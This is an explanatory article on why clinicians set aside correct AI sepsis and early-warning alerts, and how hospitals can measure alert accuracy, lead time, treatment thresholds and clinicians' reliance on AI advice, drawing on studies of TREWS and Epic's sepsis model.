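# Clinician mistrust of AI recommendations and the cost of underuse in time-sensitive care

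## Correct AI advice that clinicians do not follow

Hospitals and emergency services use AI systems to warn staff of conditions that can kill within hours or minutes, including sepsis, cardiac arrest and stroke. An AI recommendation is any output meant to prompt a clinical decision, such as an alert, a risk score, a diagnosis or a suggested treatment. Underuse means not acting, or acting late, on a correct recommendation; some papers call it under-reliance or disuse. Clinicians' mistrust of the software is one cause, but assuming that a doctor who did not act must have disbelieved the recommendation makes it easy to miss the others.

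*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary night on a medical ward. At two in the morning, an early-warning algorithm flags a patient for possible sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The patient has no fever and looks well. The algorithm has produced three sepsis alerts since the shift began, and the clinician has seconds to decide whether to trust this one. Suppose the patient does have sepsis.

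Campanelli, Soudry-Faure and colleagues (2022), in *Septic patients without obvious signs of infection at baseline*, reviewed the records of 348 people who came to a French emergency department with sepsis and ended up in intensive care. On arrival, 103 of them (about 30%) had no fever, chills, low blood pressure or other obvious sign of infection. These patients waited a median of seven hours for antibiotics, against four for the rest, and 41% died within 28 days, against 27%. Delay probably does not explain the whole gap in deaths, since a vague presentation still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for time to antibiotics. The patients also all came from one intensive care unit, so the 30% may not hold for sepsis patients in general. Still, a correct alert has most to offer these patients, because nothing at the bedside would otherwise lead a doctor to suspect sepsis, though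 this also makes the alert hard to believe.

Care is time-sensitive when a delay of minutes, as in cardiac arrest, or hours, as in sepsis, measurably worsens the outcome. For sepsis, the treatment that matters most here is antibiotics. The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidelines recommend giving them ideally within one hour when sepsis is probable, or when it is possible and the patient is in shock. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors have up to three hours to look for another explanation. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt with late treatment in 29,647 patients at 67 Michigan hospitals. Treatment counted as prompt if given within three hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure and within five hours for everyone else. After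 adjustment, 30-day mortality was 18.9% with prompt treatment and 21.0% with late treatment.

Nobody randomised these patients, so some of that difference may come from confounding, meaning that the two groups differed in some other way that also affects survival. Symptoms are an obvious possible confounder, because patients who are hard to diagnose get antibiotics late and may also be sicker. Conlon and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and the association remained. Patients without a fever are also at a disadvantage before any software is involved. In the same study, patients who had reported a fever before arrival had higher odds of prompt treatment, by about a third if they had low blood pressure and about a quarter if they did not.

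### From alert to action

The alert helps only if a clinician sees it, opens it, believes it and acts on it in time.

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a machine-learning sepsis alert in use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually complete record of how clinicians used it from April 2018 to March 2020.

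Clinicians may not see the alert at all. TREWS puts an icon in the clinician's patient list instead of showing a pop-up, which avoids interrupting anyone but makes the icon easy to overlook. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examines two Texas emergency departments that use the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. There the warning interrupts clinicians, but only when someone opens the patient's chart. If a patient looks well and nobody has a reason to open the chart, nobody gets the warning.

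When clinicians open a TREWS alert, they see the measurements that triggered it, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the status of any treatment. They can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until there is more information, but they are not required to respond.

Mistrust matters at the next step, when clinicians decide whether to believe the advice. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one of the hospitals. When the doctors disagreed with the system, they followed their own judgement. One emergency physician said it "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning everything a doctor picks up by standing next to the patient. Early feedback of this kind led the developers to hold the alert back until there was a measurable sign of organ dysfunction.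 This gave clinicians something to check, but presumably delayed the warning for some patients.

An alert can fail to change a patient's care even when clinicians believe it. Abdelqader and colleagues argue that more clinical AI tools fail because of bad implementation than because of weak models. The output may arrive too late, appear deep in the record, or identify a risk that no treatment would reduce. The ward may also be short of staff.

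Henry and colleagues looked back through hospital records and identified 9,805 visits with sepsis, of which the TREWS system had flagged 8,033. Clinicians eventually recorded a judgement on 7,603 of those alerts, but on only 5,943 within three hours, the treatment window in the sepsis guidance of the time. They confirmed 4,311 within that window, a little over half of the correct alerts. Of the other 3,722, they had dismissed 1,632 and had not yet answered 2,090.

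These figures count clicks, so they somewhat overstate the problem. A doctor could see the icon and start antibiotics without using the page, and some patients already had antibiotics on order when the alert appeared. TREWS was also a success by the standards of its time, since users of earlier alert systems typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

The steps also fail for different reasons. In the TREWS data, patients without the key signs of sepsis were as likely as others to get a prompt evaluation. But once clinicians had opened the alert, they were 28% more likely to dismiss it if those signs were missing, so they seem not to have believed it. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than ward staff to evaluate an alert promptly, though both used the same software. Henry and colleagues suggest that emergency staff may have come to trust it through greater exposure,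 or may just have had the record open more of the time, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

Clinicians also give mixed reasons for poor acceptance of AI advice. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of healthcare professionals' views, lists frequent false alarms, alert fatigue, low precision, opaque algorithms and complexity among them. Some of these are beliefs about accuracy, but alert fatigue can also wear down clinicians who know that the next alert may be right.

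### The systems in use

Sepsis alerts are a type of early-warning score, which uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Many of these scores are simple. NEWS2, widely used in English hospitals, adds up points for abnormal breathing, pulse, temperature and so on. *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals*, a 2023 survey, found that most of the digital sepsis alerts it identified build on NEWS2, usually with a trigger at five points. Other scores use statistical models fitted to data from past patients. Epic's sepsis model is among the most common and is present in more than half of US hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

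Some AI tools interpret scans or ECGs, either to make a diagnosis or to reorder the radiologist's queue, for instance by moving a chest scan with a suspected lung clot to the top. Others analyse emergency calls as they happen and warn the dispatcher that the caller may be describing a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher has very little time to weigh the warning.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, suggest diagnoses and treatments in ordinary prose. Clinicians usually see these suggestions because they asked for them, but they can still fail to use them. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to a language model did no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than both groups.

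### Four outcomes

The table divides TREWS alerts into four groups, by whether the alert was right and whether a clinician accepted it. The numbers are worked out from the published totals. An alert counts as right if the records later showed sepsis, and as accepted if a clinician confirmed it within three hours.

| | Clinician accepts in time | Clinician rejects, does not answer, or answers late |
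|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance (4,311) | Underuse (3,722) |
| **AI wrong** | Overreliance (4,276) | Appropriate reliance (19,282) |

Overreliance, also called automation bias, is acting on an incorrect recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

The table shows why an acceptance rate means little by itself. Clinicians confirmed 27% of all TREWS alerts within three hours, but they confirmed 54% of the correct alerts and 18% of the incorrect ones, so they were telling the two apart, though imperfectly. If a hospital raised the overall rate to 60%, that figure wouldn't show whether it had rescued some of the 3,722 or only given antibiotics to thousands of people without sepsis.

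Sepsis has no agreed retrospective test, so the bedside doctor may have been right about some of the 4,276 confirmed alerts that were labeled "wrong" after a later search of the records. Confirming an alert also doesn't prove that it changed anyone's mind. The table omits the 1,772 patients with sepsis whom TREWS never flagged. Clinicians who take the absence of an alert as reassurance are also overrelying on the system, but no click records it.

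In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, by which they meant overreliance, from disuse, its neglect or underutilisation. Research on AI advice makes the same distinction in different words. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions come from a review of 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices as participants. Volunteers in an experiment normally have to give an answer, but a doctor on a ward can leave the question open for four hours, so a definition of underuse for time-sensitive care has to include delay.

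### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a questionnaire can measure, but reliance is a behaviour, so measuring it requires a record of what people did with the advice.

Clinicians often follow AI advice they don't trust, or fail to follow advice they do. A nurse who distrusts a sepsis alert may start the protocol anyway because hospital policy requires it, while a doctor who trusts the alert may not act on it because they are busy resuscitating another patient. Raees and Papangelis add that people can trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. They argue that researchers can't tell from trust scores whether someone relies on AI appropriately, and should instead look case by case at which advice people took. A staff survey of trust therefore can't establish whether a particular hospital is underusing AI, however low the scores.

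Mistrust, in the sense that matters for underuse, is a belief that the AI is less reliable than it is. Part of it may be algorithm aversion, a readiness to mark advice down because a machine gave it. But low trust in a poor system is simply accurate. Trust calibration means agreement between how far clinicians trust a system and how reliable it is, and a clinician can miss in either direction. (Model calibration is a property of the software: whether, of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the event.)

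### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Whether low trust is accurate depends on how often the system is right, which can be measured in more than one way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a system flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 without it.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (855 out of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (40 out of 135, or about 30%).

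On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 8 of the 10 and 99 of the 990 others. Its positive predictive value drops to 7.5%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct alert. Staff experience the system through its positive predictive value because the alerts are what they see, while a vendor can truthfully advertise 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

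Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these false alarms often arise because designers set the trigger without considering how rare the condition is.

Real alerts can perform as badly as the invented one. Ostermayer and colleagues checked the first version of Epic's sepsis model against 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. Sepsis followed within six hours in only 550 of the 7,183 visits with an alert, a positive predictive value of 7.6%, so a doctor who dismissed an alert would have been right about twelve times in thirteen. Sensitivity over the same window was 14.7%, and specificity was 95.3%.

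However, the number of dismissals that count as underuse depends heavily on the time window for judging an alert correct. If sepsis at any point in the hospital stay makes an alert correct, the positive predictive value rises to 31.4%, and many dismissals change from appropriate reliance to underuse. But in half of all the cases counted as correct under this definition, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Such an alert may have no lead time, which is the time between the system's alert and when clinicians would otherwise have recognised the condition. A doctor who dismisses an alert because the antibiotics are already running does the patient no harm, but a simple count of unanswered correct alerts would include the case.

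## Checking whether the AI advice deserves to be followed

Ignoring an alert is a mistake only if acting on it would have helped the patient. Before a hospital tries to get clinicians to respond to more alerts, it should check how accurate the system is on its own patients and before clinicians suspect the condition, how much time a warning gains, and whether anyone can use that time to help the patient. Researchers have run most of these checks on the Epic Sepsis Model, and the second version does better on them than the first, which did badly.

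### Accuracy on local patients

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients whose data had not been used to build the model. The model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital patients (18%). It caught 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic disputed the criticism. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the model's purpose is to find patients clinicians might otherwise miss, and that each health system has to set its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. But the Michigan results look worse when judged by that purpose. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who did not get timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about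 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also counted sepsis cases differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients.

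Results from one hospital may not carry over to another. The University of Michigan also describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The study found that the first version did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of statistical model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's cut-off score so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

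| | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Median lead time before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%, so the update is an improvement, although most alerts are still false alarms. On a scale of 0 to 100, the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so the same cut-off could perform very differently at another hospital.

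Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, accounts for some of this variation. At a hospital with MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, 180 of every 10,000 patients would have sepsis. If the Oregon model kept its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 88% there, it would flag 108 of those patients and 1,178 of the 9,820 without sepsis. About 8% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 26% in Oregon.

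In reality, 20% of the alerts at MetroHealth were right, because the model's specificity was much higher there. The worked example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both usually shift when the patients change. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an extreme case when they ran the untuned second version at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), which by itself should have made alerts for older patients far more reliable. But specificity was only 68% in the older group, compared with 99% in the younger, and the positive predictive value was also lower for older patients, at 14% against 23%. A hospital therefore has to run the model on its own records, because it can't work out its own figures from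 its sepsis rate and a vendor's brochure.

Anyone checking the model also has to decide whether to count patients or individual alerts, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues used each patient's highest score, 14.5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, sepsis followed within eight hours of only 4% of alerts, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The 4% figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when she gets repeated warnings about the same patient.

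### Accuracy before clinicians suspect sepsis

A correct alert gives clinicians no new information if they have already begun to treat the patient for sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays to test how much of the first version's accuracy came from such cases. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

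The model's AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge counted. It dropped to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 with only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Under that last restriction, the model did no better than chance and caught 20% of cases at the hospital's usual cut-off. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed one of those orders before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its scores could partly reflect treatment that doctors had already started.

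Some of the drop occurs because there is less data about a patient early in a stay. A simple comparison model that used vital signs and patient history but not clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, though the Epic model's score fell further. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

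*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) makes the common error of reading this study's AUROC of 0.87 as meaning that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients. An AUROC is not a share of patients, and the model's sensitivity was 79% on that most generous count.

The second version does much better on this check. When Wong and colleagues required predictions to come before the clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC at the four health systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. But the alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later marked a patient as having sepsis, which would inflate the AUROC.

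Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham while hiding the scores from clinicians. They used three definitions of sepsis, including Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition that the model is trained to predict. It requires a suspected infection together with signs of organ dysfunction. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when the researchers removed scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. But there was little to remove, because they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from a culture or antibiotic order. When they cut off the scores at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The model still seems to have some ability to predict sepsis before doctors act, but less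 than the 0.89 suggests.

Language models will make this check more important. Dutta and colleagues expect that future sepsis models could improve by reading doctors' and nurses' notes, and they mention suspicion of infection as something a language model could extract. But if a note mentions a possible infection, someone has already thought of it. A language model could do very well on complete records by repeating what the doctor already suspected. A fair test would give it only notes written before anyone suspected the diagnosis.

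### Lead time

Ostermayer and colleagues found that in two Texas emergency departments, the first version of the sepsis alert had a median lead time of zero minutes before the onset of sepsis. Even a clinician who responded instantly to every alert would have gained little from a typical one.

The second version's median lead over clinicians was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours at the four health systems, but the lead varied widely between patients. In Oregon, at least a quarter of the correct alerts gave essentially no lead. The model also can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis, depending on the site, met the criteria before the model had a usable score, so a better staff response to alerts would not have helped them.

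A simple score can warn earlier than more complicated software. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Dana Edelson and colleagues (2024) compared six scores for general deterioration across 362,926 encounters. At the high-risk cut-off, Epic's deterioration index, a separate product from its sepsis model, gave a median warning of one hour. NEWS, an older version of the points score used in English hospitals, gave eight hours, and a machine-learning score called eCART gave eleven. Edelson co-founded the company that sells eCART, which is a reason for caution about eCART's first place but not an obvious reason to doubt that NEWS, which can be added up by hand, beat Epic's index.

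These comparisons also depend on when sepsis is considered to have started. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real cases (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 2025). The clinicians would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would, on average, prompt treatment four hours later than these clinicians would have started it.

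Eight written cases are a small basis for that number, and people may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward. In the Michigan records, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria that Kamran and colleagues used, but a quarter of the orders came more than eleven hours before. For those patients, an alert can come before the formal onset of sepsis, and so count as early for the model, but still come after the clinician has ordered antibiotics.

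### Whether acting would help

Even an accurate alert system that provides new information early will often be wrong, so clinicians need to know how likely sepsis has to be before treatment is worthwhile.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treating everyone with that probability produces an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H, so treatment is worthwhile when

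pB > (1 − p)H

Collecting the terms in p gives p(H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition is nine times the harm (H) of treating one who doesn't, the threshold for treatment is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability of having the condition. An alert that is wrong four times in five can therefore still be worth acting on. Of 100 flagged patients, the 20 with the condition gain 9H each, or 180H in total, and the other 80 lose H each, or 80H in total. Treating all 100 gives a net benefit of 100H.

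The ratio of nine is only an illustration. In the Michigan study by Conlon and colleagues, 30-day mortality was 2.1 percentage points lower with prompt antibiotics. If timing caused the whole difference, a ratio of nine would equate the harm of unnecessary antibiotics to about one death per 430 patients given them. Doctors could reasonably judge the harm to be higher or lower, depending on the drug and the patient's kidney function.

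B is also relative to what would have happened without the alert. If the doctor was going to start antibiotics in twenty minutes anyway, B is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. If the alert gets treatment started an hour or two sooner, B might be three times H, which puts the threshold at 25%, so the alert that is right one time in five no longer justifies treatment.

The threshold also depends on the proposed action. Checking on the patient or repeating a blood test does far less harm than a course of broad-spectrum antibiotics, so it makes sense at a much lower probability. Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using decision curve analysis, which applies the same trade-off to weigh a model's true alerts against its false ones across a range of thresholds. The second Epic version produced a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.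 Its positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any cut-off.

Their results also show how small the margin can be. At a balanced cut-off, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, just above a 10% threshold. That fell to 6.8% under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, and to 5.9% under the one designed for public health surveillance. Whether a typical alert justified treatment would therefore have depended on which definition of sepsis the hospital used. Prevalence can also make the difference. The Oregon model is well above the 10% threshold in its original setting, but would fall to 8% in the hypothetical hospital where sepsis is rarer.

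The positive predictive value is an average over all flagged patients, so a clinician should adjust it for what they know about the individual patient. Suppose 20% of alerts are right, so the odds of sepsis are 1 to 4. The doctor then finds an explanation for the patient's racing pulse that isn't in the record. If such explanations are three times as common among flagged patients without sepsis as among those with it, the odds fall to 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8%. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, the doctor would be right not to treat, even if this patient later turned out to have sepsis. But this adjustment works only for information the model lacks. A doctor who lowers the probability because the patient has no fever may be counting the temperature twice, since the model has already used the vital signs.

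The raw score also can't be read as a probability. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital that wants to use a threshold has to recalibrate the scores first.

### The case for ignoring alerts

AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model fired more than 140,000 times at Yale New Haven Health in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. AgileMD sells eCART, the system Yale switched to, so it has an interest in making Epic's model look bad. The 13% figure is still plausible. *Alert to Action* reports that at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals, the share of sepsis alerts that led to any action rose from 8.7% to 12.2% during 2022, which it says put them in the top tenth of Epic's customers.

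The 13% figure doesn't show that the staff failed, because only 12% of flagged patients in the Michigan validation had sepsis, and the first version identified almost nothing that clinicians hadn't already suspected. Anyone who followed every alert would have spent most of that effort on patients who didn't need it, leaving less time for patients who did.

Mirugwe argues more broadly that accuracy on a test dataset is not evidence of benefit to patients. By his account, 96.4% of AI medical devices in the US reached the market through a route that required no clinical trial evidence. Few people would criticise a doctor for declining to prescribe a drug approved that way. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which generative AI models had a pooled diagnostic accuracy of 52.1%, well below that of expert physicians. Those models are now far out of date, and he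 acknowledges that most of the studies had a high risk of bias.

The evidence that Epic's alert improves outcomes is also thin. Dutta and colleagues found one study that linked the first version to 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. It compared patients before and after the alert went live and relied on billing codes, so the hospital may have started to record milder cases. A study at MetroHealth is more encouraging. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that patients there got antibiotics sooner when the alert was on. A hospital can't tell from either result how the second version will affect its own patients.

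The argument is persuasive against giving antibiotics whenever an alert fires, but less so against checking the alert, which takes little time and can be worthwhile even when nine alerts in ten are false. Staff who never open an alert are judging alerts in general rather than the particular patient, and they will miss the correct alerts along with the false ones.

Checking alerts also takes staff time. Wong and colleagues calculated that hospitals would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts from the second version for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend roughly two to three hours per case, and they would have caught some of those cases anyway. Muting repeat alerts reduces the work but can hide a correct warning. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably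 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Ignoring most alerts could be a sensible use of time on a short-staffed ward, but it would be harder to defend if a nurse were assigned to screen them.

A sound judgement about a system can also become outdated when the system is updated. When the four health systems in Wong's study switched to the second version, the only thing they changed in the workflow was the model that triggered the alert. A clinician who had correctly learned to ignore the old alerts could easily have kept ignoring the new ones, which were right roughly twice as often. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still on the first.

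## Measuring how often correct advice is set aside

Once a hospital's alerts are accurate enough to warrant a response, it can check how often clinicians reject or miss the correct ones. Experiments can measure this directly because researchers can record a doctor's judgment before and after the doctor sees the advice. A hospital usually has only its alert log, which records when each alert appeared, who responded and what they answered.

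### Deciding before and after the advice

In the usual experiment, a clinician studies a case and commits to an answer, sees the AI's recommendation, then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Right in all 120 |
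| Wrong | Right | 50 | Switches to the right answer in 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps the right answer in 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced two measures for results like these in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance is how often the clinician switched to the AI's answer when the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%, so the clinician rejected correct advice in the other 40% of those cases. Relative self-reliance is how often the clinician kept their original answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

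Both measures leave out the 130 cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that such cases can't show whether a doctor relied on the AI, since the final answer would probably have been the same without the advice.

Simple agreement rates are misleading because they include cases that the doctor would have got right without the advice. The AI was right in 170 cases, and the doctor's final answer matched it in 150 of those, or 88%. Even without reading the advice, the doctor would have matched it in 120 cases, or 71%. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed judged reliance from final answers in roughly this way. By that method, the doctor underuses correct advice 12% of the time, compared with 40% when counting only the cases that the advice could have changed.

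Counting how often people change their minds doesn't solve the problem. The doctor in the example switched in 35 of 70 disagreements, 30 times to a right answer and five to a wrong one. A doctor who tossed a coin at every disagreement would also switch about 35 times, but 10 of those switches would be to a wrong answer.

The two measures use only a fraction of the data. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a language model that cites its sources. Both measures came to about 64% for the 46 physicians, but only 219 of the 736 decisions counted towards either. The self-reliance figure came from 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues,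 2025) applied both measures to a larger sample of 223 dermatologists.

Having to commit to an answer first may also make people more stubborn than they would be on a ward. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) avoided this in an experiment with 228 physicians. Each decided four to six complex cases and saw AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47%), which gives a baseline for the decisions made with advice.

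Averages like these can sometimes be used to calculate relative AI reliance. In the worked example, on the 170 cases where the AI was right, doctors would get 120 right without advice and 150 with it. That is a gain of 30 out of a possible 50, or 60% again. The calculation assumes that nobody abandons a right answer after seeing correct advice, and it can't identify the individual decisions in which a doctor rejected correct advice.

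### Is underuse the commoner failure?

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, concluded that when AI gives a second opinion, disuse (their word for underuse) is more common and more consequential than overreliance, the subject of much of the worry about clinical AI. Those who cite the finding include Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*.

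The evidence comes from six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals answered before and after seeing the advice. In five of them, the researchers simulated an AI that was right 78% or 80% of the time.

Cabitza and colleagues report their results as log-odds. For the knee scans, the log-odds of keeping a wrong answer rather than switching to correct advice were 1.80. Since e^1.80 is about 6, the radiologists kept about six wrong answers for each one they corrected, so relative AI reliance was about 1 in 7, or 14%. The table shows all six results converted this way, with the converted 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The values are approximate because the published formula uses slightly different denominators.

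| Task | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 14% (8–23%) | 89% (75–96%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% (57–91%) | 88% (73–95%) |
| ECGs | 45% (29–62%) | 82% (60–93%) |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 40% (27–55%) | 83% (75–89%) |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 33% (21–48%) | 85% (77–90%) |
| Grading of ulcerative colitis | 31% (20–45%) | 77% (67–85%) |

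In every study, clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice, so the claim is right about the direction of the difference. The difference is small for the spinal X-rays, where seven specialists read 12 images each. The stronger claim, that clinicians reject correct advice more often than they accept it, is clearly supported in only three of the six studies (knee MRI, capsule endoscopy and colitis). The ECG and colonoscopy results are inconclusive, and the spinal specialists accepted correct advice far more often than they rejected it. Cabitza and colleagues nevertheless describe disuse as consistent in all the studies except the spinal one. They also give two different pooled values, 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table, though both imply that clinicians accepted correct advice roughly a third of the time.

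Clinicians who rarely accept AI advice aren't necessarily making a mistake. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, only the AI is right in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8), and only the doctor is right in another 16%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a doctor with no other way to tell which answer is right loses nothing by never switching. In two of the six studies, the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so there was even less reason to switch.

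It is therefore worth comparing how often clinicians followed correct and wrong advice. The radiologists who read knee scans switched to about 14% of correct suggestions and 11% of wrong ones, so they seem to have ignored most of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The spinal specialists switched to about 79% of correct suggestions and 12% of wrong ones.

Cabitza and colleagues combine their results in *Calibrating Reliance* into a single score for appropriate reliance, and the 28% average deserves less weight than it has received. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe it as well below chance, but chance is not 50% on this score, because when the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident. If the doctor in the worked example never changed in confidence, they would score 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, which Cabitza and colleagues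 class as "poor". Even if the same doctor had also accepted all the correct advice and resisted all the wrong advice, the score would be only 35%.

All six experiments used an online questionnaire. Participants weren't also caring for a deteriorating patient, and they couldn't decline to answer. A sepsis alert may also reach a doctor who hasn't yet formed a view of the patient and so has no first answer to defend. The experiments are decent evidence that underuse is common when AI gives a second opinion on a scan or video, but they can't be used to estimate how often doctors set aside correct alerts in a hospital.

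### What the TREWS log contains

The fullest published alert log comes from TREWS, the sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Before each hospital switched the system on, the developers set its threshold to catch 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases. When an alert appears, a nurse can screen it and pass it to a doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. An alert counts as evaluated once the doctor or provider has confirmed or dismissed it.

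These answers are voluntary, so they are more informative than clicks on a pop-up that the user has to close. Henry and colleagues mention in their interview study that one of the hospitals had used a pop-up sepsis alert before TREWS.

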